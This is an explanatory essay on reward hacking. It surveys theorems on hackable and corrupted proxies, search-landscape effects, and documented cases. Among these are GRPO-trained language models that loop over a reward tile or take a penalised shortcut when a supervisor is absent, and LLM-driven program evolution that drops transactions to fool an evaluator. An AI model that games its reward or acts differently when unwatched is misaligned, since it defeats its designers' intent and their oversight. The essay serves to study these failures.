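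Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a hackable proxy covers this situation. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference policy is to pick one of the ten robots at random, its expected true score is 4.5, while the robot that maximises distance scores 0.

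Real landscapes are not shuffled, so the search method can also matter, by affecting which of several unintended policies the search reaches.

### Three kinds of claim

Several theorems are relevant to proxies, but it is easy to read more into them than they prove. An average-case claim is about the average over a set of possibilities, such as C being good in half of the eight assignments. A worst-case claim is about the least favourable possibility. For example, whichever of the three policies the engineer picks, some assignment makes it bad. An existence claim requires only one example. In four of the eight assignments, for instance, the proxy and the true score rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

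An existence claim can be true even when the search selects a good option. In the assignment 1, 0, 1, the proxy wrongly ranks B above A, but the search selects C, which is good.

### When the reward signal may be corrupt

The result most similar to the no-free-lunch theorem is a worst-case result in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). The paper studies agents that observe a reward which may differ from the true one. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. The paper measures performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than an agent that knew the true rewards from the start.

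Their theorem assumes that every true reward function is possible and that every way of corrupting it is too. The worst-case regret of any policy is then at least half of the largest possible. The proof pairs each world with its mirror image, and a small version of it works like this:

1. The sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Either it is right, or it is exactly wrong and the kitchen is the good place.
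2. The robot gets the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both.
3. If it spends 70% of its time in the shower, it gets an average true reward of 0.7 in one world and 0.3 in the other. An informed robot would get 1 in either, so the regrets are 0.3 and 0.7.
4. The two regrets add up to 1 however the robot divides its time, so the larger is at least 0.5.

Whatever the robot does, its regret averages 0.5 over the two worlds, which is again the level expected by chance. The theorem concerns the larger of the two regrets. Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one.

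A second theorem in the paper is more worrying because it assumes that observed reward matches true reward in all but a few states. It also assumes that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Even so, for some sets of possible worlds that meet these assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward has a worst-case regret close to the maximum. When 100 states might be corrupt and only two are, this regret is 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward does just as badly. After exploring, it also settles on one state, and in one of the worlds consistent with everything it has seen, that state is corrupt and nearly worthless.

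This is still a worst case, in which the corruption affects exactly the states the agent seeks. Everitt and colleagues point out that this happened in the failures they describe, and that it would be very unlikely if corrupt states were scattered at random. An agent that looks for high readings will tend to find the inflated ones. That is a good reason to worry about strong search, but it comes from selection on an imperfect signal and would apply without any no-free-lunch theorem.

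The paper offers two ways around this problem. One is to let the agent learn about a state while it is in another, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether showering is really so valuable. If at most q states are corrupt, it is enough that the agent can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case most of the observations must be right, so three states are enough when one is corrupt.

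The other escape is quantilisation, which picks at random among the states with high observed rewards instead of going to the highest. If a share c of the states is corrupt, and the conditions above hold, the regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √c)²

This is about 0.06 when 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.19 when 1% are, and 0.53 when 10% are. The same idea helps with the ten robots, where picking at random from the five that travel furthest gives an expected true score of 6, compared with 4.5 for a random robot and 0 for the diver.

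Everitt and colleagues warn, however, that quantilisation can give little protection when applied to policies, because many high-scoring policies may all get their reward from the same corrupt state. For example, a GA's 50 best robots could all dive in slightly different ways.

### Pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly

If corruption can be bad in the worst case, an engineer might look for a proxy that can never mislead her. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when such a proxy exists in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

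The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is safe, because no gain on the proxy can come with a larger loss in the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the other two. Ignoring differences in value between rooms can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is safe. But if the kitchen is worth 3, that proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

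The main theorem covers sets of policies that include all small adjustments to some policy's action probabilities. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies as the true reward does, or if either reward gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies, and moving in that direction raises the policy's value under that reward. If the proxy and the true reward point in different directions, some small move raises one and lowers the other. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy doesn't help, because it still contains small adjustments in every direction.

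This is an existence claim. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair even if the difference in true reward is negligible. It also counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which a search is unlikely to visit. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They also cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues wrote proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five. Hacking is therefore common enough to take seriously, but hackability alone doesn't predict it.

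For any true reward on a finite set of policies, there is a non-constant proxy that ranks the policies differently and is still unhackable, provided the policies' action frequencies do not lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this last condition to correct a gap in the theorem. A result of this kind may be of little use to an engineer, even though the networks a computer can represent are also finite in number. The proof changes the true reward gradually until two unequal policies become tied, so the guaranteed proxy may be little more than the true reward with a tie in it, and the engineer would have to know the true reward to construct it.

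*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the question to simulators. A simulator is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in simulation but lower in reality, as when a dive works only because the simulated floor is too slippery. Exploitability is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and on finite sets the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy don't guarantee an unexploitable simulator. The paper's workaround is to ignore small reversals and plan only over a horizon short enough to rule out larger ones.

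For rewards, Skalse and colleagues recommend restricting which policies the search can reach, limiting how hard it optimises, or using methods that don't maximise a reward. They also advise checking a trained policy before deploying it.

### What the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a result that comes closer than the no-free-lunch theorems to predicting proxy-satisfying behaviour. In their model, the designer cares about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of them. If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum, because otherwise the optimiser could lower it further and spend the freed resources on something the proxy rewards.

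Suppose a robot divides ten units of effort between speed and care, and the engineer values each at the square root of the effort spent on it. The proxy rewards only speed:

| Speed | Care | Value to the engineer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Optimising speed first raises the value and then lowers it. The final loss is modest here because care can't fall below zero, and under the formula the value at zero care is low but not disastrous. The main theorem gives the condition for disaster. Suppose the engineer picks any level of value, and the achievable states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set, so that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either unachievable or below that level. Then if some omitted attribute can fall low enough, fully optimising the proxy brings the value below the chosen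 level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system that optimises advertising revenue and engagement quality but leaves out content diversity and user well-being. Overall value rises for a while, then levels off and falls.

This result holds for every optimiser that eventually reaches the top of the proxy, so it is neither an average nor a worst case over search methods. It depends entirely on the assumed trade-off between speed and care. If careful robots were also the fastest, optimising speed would do no harm. The result also describes only the end of the search, and a search that stalls halfway might stop at the best point in the table.

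Two ways to avoid this result follow from its assumptions. The designer can hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain, but it is hard to protect a long list of things nobody has written down. Or she can keep updating the proxy to reward whatever currently brings her the most value per unit of resources. In the table, that means rewarding speed until it reaches 5 and then stopping. Updating works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. If the robot can waste resources, the safest choice in the model is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining both methods leads to the best achievable state.

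### Inferring what the designer wants

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a program can't replace incomplete hand-written proxies with the true objective by observing human behaviour alone. The paper models a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's mistakes. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough.

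Suppose the engineer demonstrates walking by steering the robot slowly and carefully across the room. She may value care and steer well, value speed and steer badly, or value nothing and steer that way out of habit. All three explanations predict the same movements, so more demonstrations won't distinguish between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations, the usual way around a no-free-lunch result, fails when inferring what a person wants from their behaviour. A program that reproduces the behaviour needs only a few more lines to add a planner that ignores all rewards, or a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does. These useless explanations are therefore among the simplest available. Reversing both the reward and the planner also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little complexity, so simplicity can't distinguish what the person wants from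 its exact opposite. They also argue that any sensible explanation is more complex than the useless ones, but this is a conjecture, supported mostly by how much human judgements of rationality vary.

The result shows that a learning program can't rule out the reversed reward from observation and simplicity alone, but it doesn't imply that the program will choose that reward. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with the half-maximum bound from Everitt and colleagues to conclude that acting on an inferred reward could lead to very bad results in the worst case. To avoid this, they add normative assumptions, such as that people are roughly competent at getting what they want. People must already share assumptions like this, since they often agree about what someone else was trying to do.

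### A theorem that does predict convergence

It is possible to prove that training converges to behaviour that satisfies only part of the designer's aim, if the proof starts from the structure of the rewards. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, did this for language models trained on the sum of two rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for a short answer. Their model of the choice has three options:

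- Doing neither earns nothing.
- Going for brevity always earns the brevity reward, and is also correct with probability η.
- Going for correctness earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the correctness reward with probability ρ and nothing the rest of the time.

If each reward is worth 1, aiming for brevity earns (1 − η)(1 − ρ) more on average, because short answers are easier to produce than correct ones. When η and ρ are both below 1, this difference is positive, and Li and colleagues prove that an idealised GRPO without sampling noise converges to aiming for brevity from any starting point, even if the model begins by mostly aiming for correctness.

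With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, brevity earns a proxy reward of 1.10 and correctness earns 1.01. If the designer's true reward is 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for a short one, brevity earns a true reward of 0.19 and correctness earns 0.83. Choosing brevity for its 0.09 advantage on the proxy therefore gives up more than three quarters of the true reward available from correctness. This counts as hacking only because of what the designer wants, since the same training would produce the intended behaviour if she cared enough about brevity.

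Li and colleagues also prove that a small change to the score reverses the outcome. If the brevity reward counts only when the answer is correct, the idealised training converges to trying for correct answers, provided that these attempts sometimes succeed. In an experiment with Qwen3-4B, the model solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts under the changed score, compared with 22.0% under the plain sum. The convergence proof is specific to GRPO, but the difference in average reward comes from the score, so the same concern applies to using an ES on the plain sum.

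## Landscape features that favour unintended solutions

An engineer may want a robot to walk, but diving can also raise its distance score. Few searches always find the highest score, so she cannot predict the result from the scores alone. The result also depends on where uphill steps lead, how often mutations produce each behaviour, and how much a policy's weights can change before its behaviour breaks down. Each of these factors can favour either walking or a hack, meaning a policy that scores well without doing what she intends.

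### Deception

A fitness landscape is deceptive when higher scores lead away from the best or intended solution. This sense of deception is unrelated to AI systems misleading people.

The standard example is a trap function. Take a string of five binary components and score it by how many ones it contains:

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

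The best string is 11111, but nearly every uphill step removes a one. A search that starts with three ones or fewer and accepts only improvements always ends at 00000, with a score of 4. From a string with four ones, all five neighbours are improvements, but only one is the best string. A search that picks its uphill steps at random therefore finds the best string from an average of 2 of the 32 starting points.

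Deceptive landscapes can have few local optima. Four of these traps placed side by side form a 20-component string with only 16 local optima, yet an uphill walk from a random start reaches the best string about once in 65,500 attempts.

A search for a policy that makes a two-legged robot walk could get stuck on falling. If the search selects for distance, an untrained robot that throws itself forward scores higher than one that attempts a short, unsteady step, so the search improves the fall. A better search will help the engineer only if a good walk would eventually cover more distance than the best fall.

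### Novelty search in a maze

In 2011, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested a drastic remedy for deception, which was to ignore the objective. Their method, novelty search, rewards a policy for behaving differently from the others:

1. Describe each policy's behaviour with a few numbers, such as where the robot ends up.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier novel ones.
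3. Take the average distance to those k behaviours as the policy's novelty.
4. Breed from the most novel policies, and add a policy to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.

Suppose three earlier robots fell at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres. With k = 3, another robot that falls at 1.0 metres has a novelty of 0.07, while one that staggers to 3 metres has a novelty of 2. Once the archive contains the common ways of falling, staying upright is one of the few remaining ways to score high novelty. But a robot that dives to 15 metres has a novelty of 14, so novelty search will find dives too.

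Lehman and Stanley's main test used a simulated wheeled robot in two mazes. The objective search scored each robot by how close it finished to the goal, and dead ends near the goal made this score deceptive. Novelty search compared only the robots' final positions. Both used NEAT with the same settings, and a control version selected parents at random. The table shows how many of 40 runs reached the goal:

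| Selection | Medium maze | Hard maze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Random | 21 | 4 |

In the medium maze, the objective search took about three times as many evaluations as novelty search. In the hard maze, it did no better than random selection. This is strong evidence of deception, because the searches differed only in how they chose parents.

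However, the mazes don't show that deception produces reward hacking. A robot gets the highest score by reaching the goal, which is also what the researchers wanted, so when the objective search failed to produce the intended behaviour, it also failed to maximise the score.

When researchers removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could drive off into empty space, where every new position counted as novel. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs and the objective search in 2, which is not a significant difference.

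A long description of behaviour did not cause the same problem. In the closed maze, the researchers recorded each robot's position 200 times, which gave 400 numbers per robot, and novelty search did about as well as before. They attribute this to the walls, which limit what a robot can do, and to NEAT starting with small networks, which tend to produce simple behaviours first. The choice of description did matter, because when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, robots in different corridors could have the same description, and novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs.

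Quality-diversity methods combine novelty with the objective. Gašperov and Đurasević (2023), in *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search*, describe them as searching for high-scoring policies in many niches, each covering one type of behaviour. MAP-Elites, one such method, can divide behaviours into a grid of niches. If two numbers describe each behaviour and each number is split into ten ranges, the grid has 100 niches. With ten numbers it has 10 billion, far more than any search could fill. A variant avoids this by dividing the space into irregular regions. But if there are few regions, each covers a wide range of behaviours, so a dive and a walk are more likely to compete for the same niche.

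Whether a quality-diversity search keeps the walk depends on how the engineer describes behaviour. If she uses the average height of the robot's body, the dive and the walk fall into different niches and she can choose between them, but to pick height she must already suspect that robots might dive. If she uses sideways drift, a straight dive and a straight walk share a niche, and the search keeps only the dive because it goes further.

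Novelty search may also have traps. Gašperov and Đurasević use the term "dissimila" for policies whose mutated copies behave very differently from the parent but much like one another, and they conjecture that such policies act as local optima. For example, a robot that barely balances might fall in the same way after almost any mutation. The fall looks new, so the search selects it, but it doesn't lead to further new behaviour.

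### The arrival of the frequent

A search can also favour a hack simply because mutations produce it more often. Suppose a robot stands still, one mutation in 1,000 makes it dive, and one in 1,000,000 makes it walk. A genetic algorithm (GA) that tests 100 mutated policies per generation will, on average, produce its first dive after about 10 generations and its first walk after about 10,000. The chance that it produces a walk in those first 10 generations is 0.1%.

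Selection can't favour a policy that doesn't exist yet, so the population may consist entirely of policies that dive before any policy walks, even if walking would score higher. Finding a walking policy then depends on how often a mutation turns a policy that dives into one that walks, which could be never.

Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, gave the effect its name. They studied RNA, a molecule whose sequence of letters determines how it folds. Many sequences fold into the same structure, and some structures have vastly more sequences than others. In a genetically diverse population, the median time to discover a structure is about

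T = ln 2 / (N × L × μ × φ)

where N is the population size, L the length of the sequence, μ the mutation rate per letter, and φ the share of mutations from the current structure that lead to the new one. The product NLμ is the number of mutations per generation. With 100 mutations per generation, the formula gives medians of about 7 generations for the dive and 7,000 for the walk. (Medians are lower than averages here because a few searches take very long.)

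The inverse relationship with φ also holds when all members of the population are nearly identical, but a larger population then explores no faster, because its members keep producing the same mutants.

Schaper and Louis tested this on all 1.1 trillion RNA sequences of 20 letters, which fold into 11,219 structures. Starting from a common structure, simulated populations found the most accessible alternatives in about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, they still hadn't found more than 42% of the structures that a single mutation could have produced. Schaper and Louis estimate that finding all of them would take more than 10 trillion generations.

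They then let two structures compete, using sequences of 12 letters. Both were fitter than the starting structure, but 6.7% of mutations led to the common one and only 0.15% to the rare one. No single mutation could turn one into the other, so they were separate peaks. In populations of 1,000, the common structure was much more likely to take over, even when the rare one was much fitter.

The effect also seems to matter outside simulations. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that randomly sampling sequences, without selection, predicts well how often each structure occurs in nature. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* found a similar bias, with some outcomes more common than others, in all three biophysical systems it examined: RNA, protein folding and self-assembling tiles.

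Applying this to policies requires care, because a behaviour can be common overall but inaccessible from where the search is. Schaper and Louis found structures that many sequences produce but that no single mutation could reach from the starting structure. If an engineer samples random networks and sees mostly dives, she learns how common dives are overall, but not how often mutations of her current network produce them.

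An unintended solution can also be so rare that the search is unlikely to find it. If one mutation in 1,000 produces a walk and one in 1,000,000 produces a dive, a GA that stops after 200 generations will have found walkers but will have only about a 2% chance of having found a dive. Running it for 10,000 generations raises that chance to about 63%, if walkers produce dives at the same rate.

### Random networks that fit the score

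An even simpler search draws all the weights at random until a policy passes every test. It doesn't use fitness to choose where to look next, so deception can't affect it. Its result depends on the volume of weight space that each kind of passing policy fills.

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) used this guess-and-check method to train image classifiers. It examined why large neural networks do well on new examples, even though they could fit their training examples in many useless ways. A common explanation is that gradient descent, the standard training method, steers networks toward good solutions.

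To show that useless solutions exist, Chiang and colleagues trained networks to classify 11 training examples correctly and 5 test examples wrongly. Ordinary training doesn't produce such networks. They then tried guess-and-check on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 2 to 32 training images and a network of more than 10,000 weights. The networks it found classified new images about as well as networks trained by gradient descent, as did networks found by other gradient-free methods.

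The result supports the volume hypothesis, which holds that most of the weight settings that fit the training data also work on new data. The small training sets are a serious limitation, but hard to avoid. If a random network had an independent 50% chance of labelling each image correctly, fitting 16 images would take about 65,000 guesses and fitting 32 would take about 4 billion.

A policy can work on new data without doing what the engineer intends. Suppose a robot gets a point for reaching the door, and in every training room a lamp hangs above the door. Heading for the lamp and heading for the door both earn the point every time, in training and in any new room with the same arrangement. The volume hypothesis predicts that guess-and-check will find whichever rule fills more of the parameter space. The image experiments couldn't reveal a difference between intended and unintended rules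 like these, because their test images came from the same source as the training images.

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) give a reason to expect simple rules to fill more of the weight space. They consider a network drawn at random from all those that fit the training data, and assume that some much smaller network could also explain the data. Suppose the smaller network has 5 units per layer and the large one has 1,000. Reproducing the small network inside the large one only requires controlling the weights that feed 5 units in each layer, or about 5,000 weights per layer. The other 995,000 can take almost any value, because nothing uses their results. If a rule needs 50 units per layer, about 50,000 weights per layer have to be right.

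They proved that the random network's error rate on new data is at most roughly

w × d × W × D / n

ignoring constants and logarithms, where w and d are the width and depth of the small network, W and D those of the large one, and n the number of training examples. If recognising a lamp takes fewer units than recognising a door, the same construction guarantees more volume for the lamp rule. It guarantees only a minimum for each, however, so the door rule could still fill more space in some other way.

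Madhow and Wang also allow for wrong training labels. A few wrong labels do limited harm, even if an adversary chooses them, because a small addition to the network can memorise them without changing much else. But reward hacks often involve errors that follow a pattern, such as a sensor that counts every slide as a walk. If a small network can reproduce the wrong scores, the theorem for clean data applies to them, so a random network should learn the error.

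The volume hypothesis may not hold for all networks. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, and proves that guess-and-check does worse on new data as the model gets wider, while gradient descent still does well. Making the model deeper helps guess-and-check. Madhow and Wang's bound also gets weaker as the large network gets wider, so the two results are compatible.

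*Neural Redshift* (2024) accepts the experiments by Chiang and colleagues but disputes the title of their paper. It attributes the result to standard network architectures, which tend to compute simple functions even with random weights. Guess-and-check lost its advantage when the researchers used an architecture without this bias. Changing a network's architecture may therefore change which hacks are common, even if the task and the score stay the same.

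### Survival of the flattest

Once the search has found both behaviours, the width of their fitness peaks affects which one spreads. Suppose robots reproduce in proportion to the distance they reach, and the population contains divers that reach 15 metres and walkers that reach 9. If half the divers' offspring still dive and 95% of the walkers' offspring still walk, the divers' effective reproduction rate is 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 and the walkers' is 9 × 0.95 = 8.55. The walkers take over, even though every intact diver outscores every walker.

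Claus Wilke and colleagues named this "survival of the flattest" in 2001, after experiments with self-replicating computer programs. In each of 12 pairs, a fast replicator competed against a slower one that had evolved under more frequent mutation. Once they raised the mutation rate far enough, the slower program won in every pair. The slower programs sat on lower but flatter peaks, so mutations harmed their offspring less.

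Schaper and Louis also saw survival of the flattest in RNA at high mutation rates, where it put the rare structure at a further disadvantage. They stress that it differs from the arrival of the frequent. Survival of the flattest is a competition between structures that are both present, while the arrival of the frequent can decide the outcome before the rare structure has appeared.

A GA's method of selecting parents can remove the flatness effect. Any diver ranks above any walker, so if the GA keeps the top 20 of 100 policies as parents, the divers will spread as long as more than one in five of their offspring still dive. Elitism also carries the best diver forward unchanged, however fragile it is.

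An evolution strategy (ES) does respond to width, because it climbs the smoothed score. This table uses the same formula as the earlier example of the dive and the walk, h × w/√(w² + σ²) for a peak of height h and width w, to compare two pairs of distant peaks. One pair has a narrow hack and the other has a wide one:

| σ | Narrow hack (h = 2, w = 0.2) | Wide intended peak (h = 1, w = 1) | Wide hack (h = 0.8, w = 1) | Narrow intended peak (h = 1, w = 0.2) |
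| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 1.41 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

The wide intended peak overtakes the narrow hack once σ exceeds about 0.38. In the other pair, the intended peak has the higher raw score, but the wide hack overtakes it once σ exceeds about 0.15. With σ at 0.5, the engineer therefore gets the intended solution in the first pair but the hack in the second. When σ is very large, the peak with the larger h × w wins.

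The starting point also matters, because a wide peak attracts the search from further away, even if it is lower after smoothing. For example, when the narrow hack is 4 units from the wide intended peak and σ is 0.1, the smoothed hack is still nearly twice as high. But an ES that starts between the peaks will climb toward the intended one unless it starts within about 0.85 units of the hack.

There is good evidence that ES finds wider regions than GAs and some gradient methods do, but those experiments compared scores and did not test whether the solutions were intended. Hacks could occupy wide or narrow regions. A robot that exploits a rounding error in the simulator probably needs very exact weights. A robot that falls forward instead of walking may not, since there are far more ways to fall than to walk.

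### Language models that lock in

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes a search that settled on a hack before trying the alternative. Çağatan and Zhao adapted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, so that a language model could read each grid as text and choose its moves. In some environments, the model receives an observed reward, while the researchers also record a hidden reward that measures what they actually want.

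Four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, were trained using GRPO. Before training, the models scored near the bottom on both rewards, with no gap between the two scores, so the gap that appeared later came from the training.

In Boat Race, the model should complete laps of a small track, and it receives a reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. All four models instead learned to step back and forth over one arrow. For the two larger models, observed reward settled at about 22 while hidden reward ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. Çağatan and Zhao report that the models never sampled the lap-completing policy during training.

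They describe the loop as a locally rewarding strategy that kept the models from finding the best one, which sounds like a trap function. Their numbers also fit another explanation. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training in this environment and got an observed reward of only 24, hardly more than the loop. (They give about 50 as the maximum observed reward, but they inferred it from the original benchmark and limited their own episodes to 50 steps.) If the loop and the laps earn about the same reward, selection on the proxy will barely favour either, and a search will tend to keep whichever it finds first, which is closer to the arrival of the frequent than to deception.

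GRPO can reinforce only what it samples, and Çağatan and Zhao used groups of four attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 completed a lap, only about one group in 2,500 would contain a completed lap. The share of attempts that complete a lap also depends on the starting weights, since laps were evidently common for Qwen3-235B-Thinking.

In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty, but the model's observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present. The trained models took the shortcut. With 7 billion weights, two of three runs reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. With 14 billion, the figures were about 40 and 25, though Çağatan and Zhao had to stop that training before it had fully converged. They blame a failure to explore here too, because the models never found the safe path. But when the supervisor is away, the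 shortcut is quicker and adds no penalty to the observed reward, so a model that did find the safe path would have no incentive to keep using it.

Lock-in can also happen when the reward is correct. In Island Navigation, the observed reward matches what the designers want, yet most of the models learned to walk into the water as if it were the goal. This ended the episode quickly, which scored better than wandering around because each step carries a small penalty. One run of the largest model reached the real goal and scored close to the maximum, but other runs did not.

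Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies on the smaller models. Neither giving credit for individual steps nor showing the model more of its own history made a difference. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it. A small reward for randomness in the model's choice of words had no effect on the hacks, and a larger one made the output incoherent. This fits their view that the models need to pursue a different route consistently, rather than vary their wording from moment to moment.

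The study used a gradient method, so it doesn't show that an ES or a GA would lock in the same way. It also didn't measure how often the starting models would have completed a lap in, say, a million attempts, which would have tested the explanation based on frequency.

### Measuring access, volume and width for hacks

To predict which policy a search will reach, the engineer needs numbers for both the hack and the intended behaviour. Researchers have made the relevant kinds of measurement, but on other things:

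| Quantity | What to measure | Existing measurements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | How often mutations of the current policy produce each behaviour, and whether uphill steps lead there | RNA structures, by Schaper and Louis |
| Volume | How much of the space of high-scoring weights each behaviour fills | Random image classifiers, by Chiang and colleagues, who tested accuracy on new images |
| Width | How far the weights can move before each behaviour breaks down | Control policies, by Nisioti and colleagues, who tested whether each policy still solved its task |

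No published study appears to have measured any of these features for both a known hack and its intended alternative. Çağatan and Zhao come closest because they recorded both rewards throughout training, but this shows only where the search ended up and not which solutions were available to it.

The engineer could measure access for her own robot by making 10,000 mutated copies of the starting policy, running them all, and watching those that score well. If 12 dive and none walk, dives arise about once in 800 mutations, and she can be 95% confident that walks arise less than once in 3,300. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that arises once in a million mutations, she would need about three million copies.

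Measuring width takes fewer runs but requires an example of each behaviour. A researcher may have to produce the walker herself, perhaps by training it on a more careful score. She then adds increasing noise to copies of both policies until half the walker's copies stop walking and half the diver's copies stop diving. Volume is the hardest to measure, because random weights almost never produce a high score on a difficult task. Access and width are also more useful than volume for an ES or a GA that starts from a known policy, since the search never samples the whole space.

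## Recorded cases of evolutionary search exploiting its score

Much of what we know about how evolutionary search exploits its score comes from individual cases. The best-known collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and colleagues, contains fact-checked, first-hand accounts from researchers.

A collection of anecdotes can't show how often evolutionary search exploits its score. Researchers contribute the runs that surprised them, and nobody counts the runs that went as planned. But many surprising cases are also lost, because researchers usually throw unexpected results away, according to the podcast page for Software Engineering Daily's *Digital Evolution with Joel Lehman, Dusan Misevic, and Jeff Clune*. Hacks could therefore be more or less common than the anecdotes suggest.

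### Faults in the simulator

In one case from the collection, Robert Feldt evolved programs in the 1990s to control the brakes that stop a landing aircraft. The score rewarded low forces on the aircraft and its pilot. Some programs scored almost perfectly, which made Feldt suspicious. They were producing forces that would have wrecked a real aircraft, but the numbers were too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a gentle landing.

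A similar fault turned up in the Atari game Q\*bert, in which the player hops between platforms. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks with 1.7 million weights on eight games, using a simple ES from the 1970s. Each round tested 798 noisy copies of a central policy, then moved that policy by a weighted average of the noise in the best 50. One Q\*bert policy completed the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. The platforms blinked and the score climbed to almost a million before time ran out, but the game did not advance to the second level. The researchers saw this when watching the policy play but could not explain it.

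The exploit was unreliable. The same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in how many idle moves they began with. Its average was about 263,000, roughly what it would get if the other eight games each scored near a million. Two more training runs with the same settings averaged only 16,673 and 5,137. Chrabaszcz and colleagues counted finding the bug as an achievement of the method and reported no fix. That is reasonable if the aim is to get points, but the exploit would be a failure if the aim were to play the game as its designers intended.

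### Measurements that miss part of the task

Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures in 1994 and scored them by how fast they moved. Some evolved to be tall and rigid, and scored well by falling over instead of walking. The simulator was correct, since a tall body does move fast as it falls. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

Charles Ofria wanted to block mutations that made his self-copying programs copy faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates levelled off, then began to rise again, because programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received the test environment's particular inputs. Ofria randomised those inputs, but programs then evolved that used their faster behaviour only part of the time, so some of them passed the test. He finally measured copying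 rates in the main environment instead.

The ES in *Back to Basics* found a second Q\*bert strategy that didn't rely on a bug. The policy waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points to replace the lost life. The policy repeated this indefinitely instead of finishing the level.

Language models that write programs produce the same kind of failure. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, tested three program-evolution systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks, with 40 runs per system and task. One task was to schedule 300 transactions, in three workloads of 100, so that they finish quickly. The score was

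1,000,000 / (1 + makespan)

where the makespan is the time the schedule takes. EvoX's best program scheduled everything in 227 units of time and scored 4,386. AdaEvolve's best took 46 units and scored 21,277, because it scheduled one transaction from each workload and left out the other 99. The evaluator checked that the listed transactions formed a valid order, but not that all of them were there. OpenEvolve's best program scored 4,973 and left out about 45 transactions in one workload.

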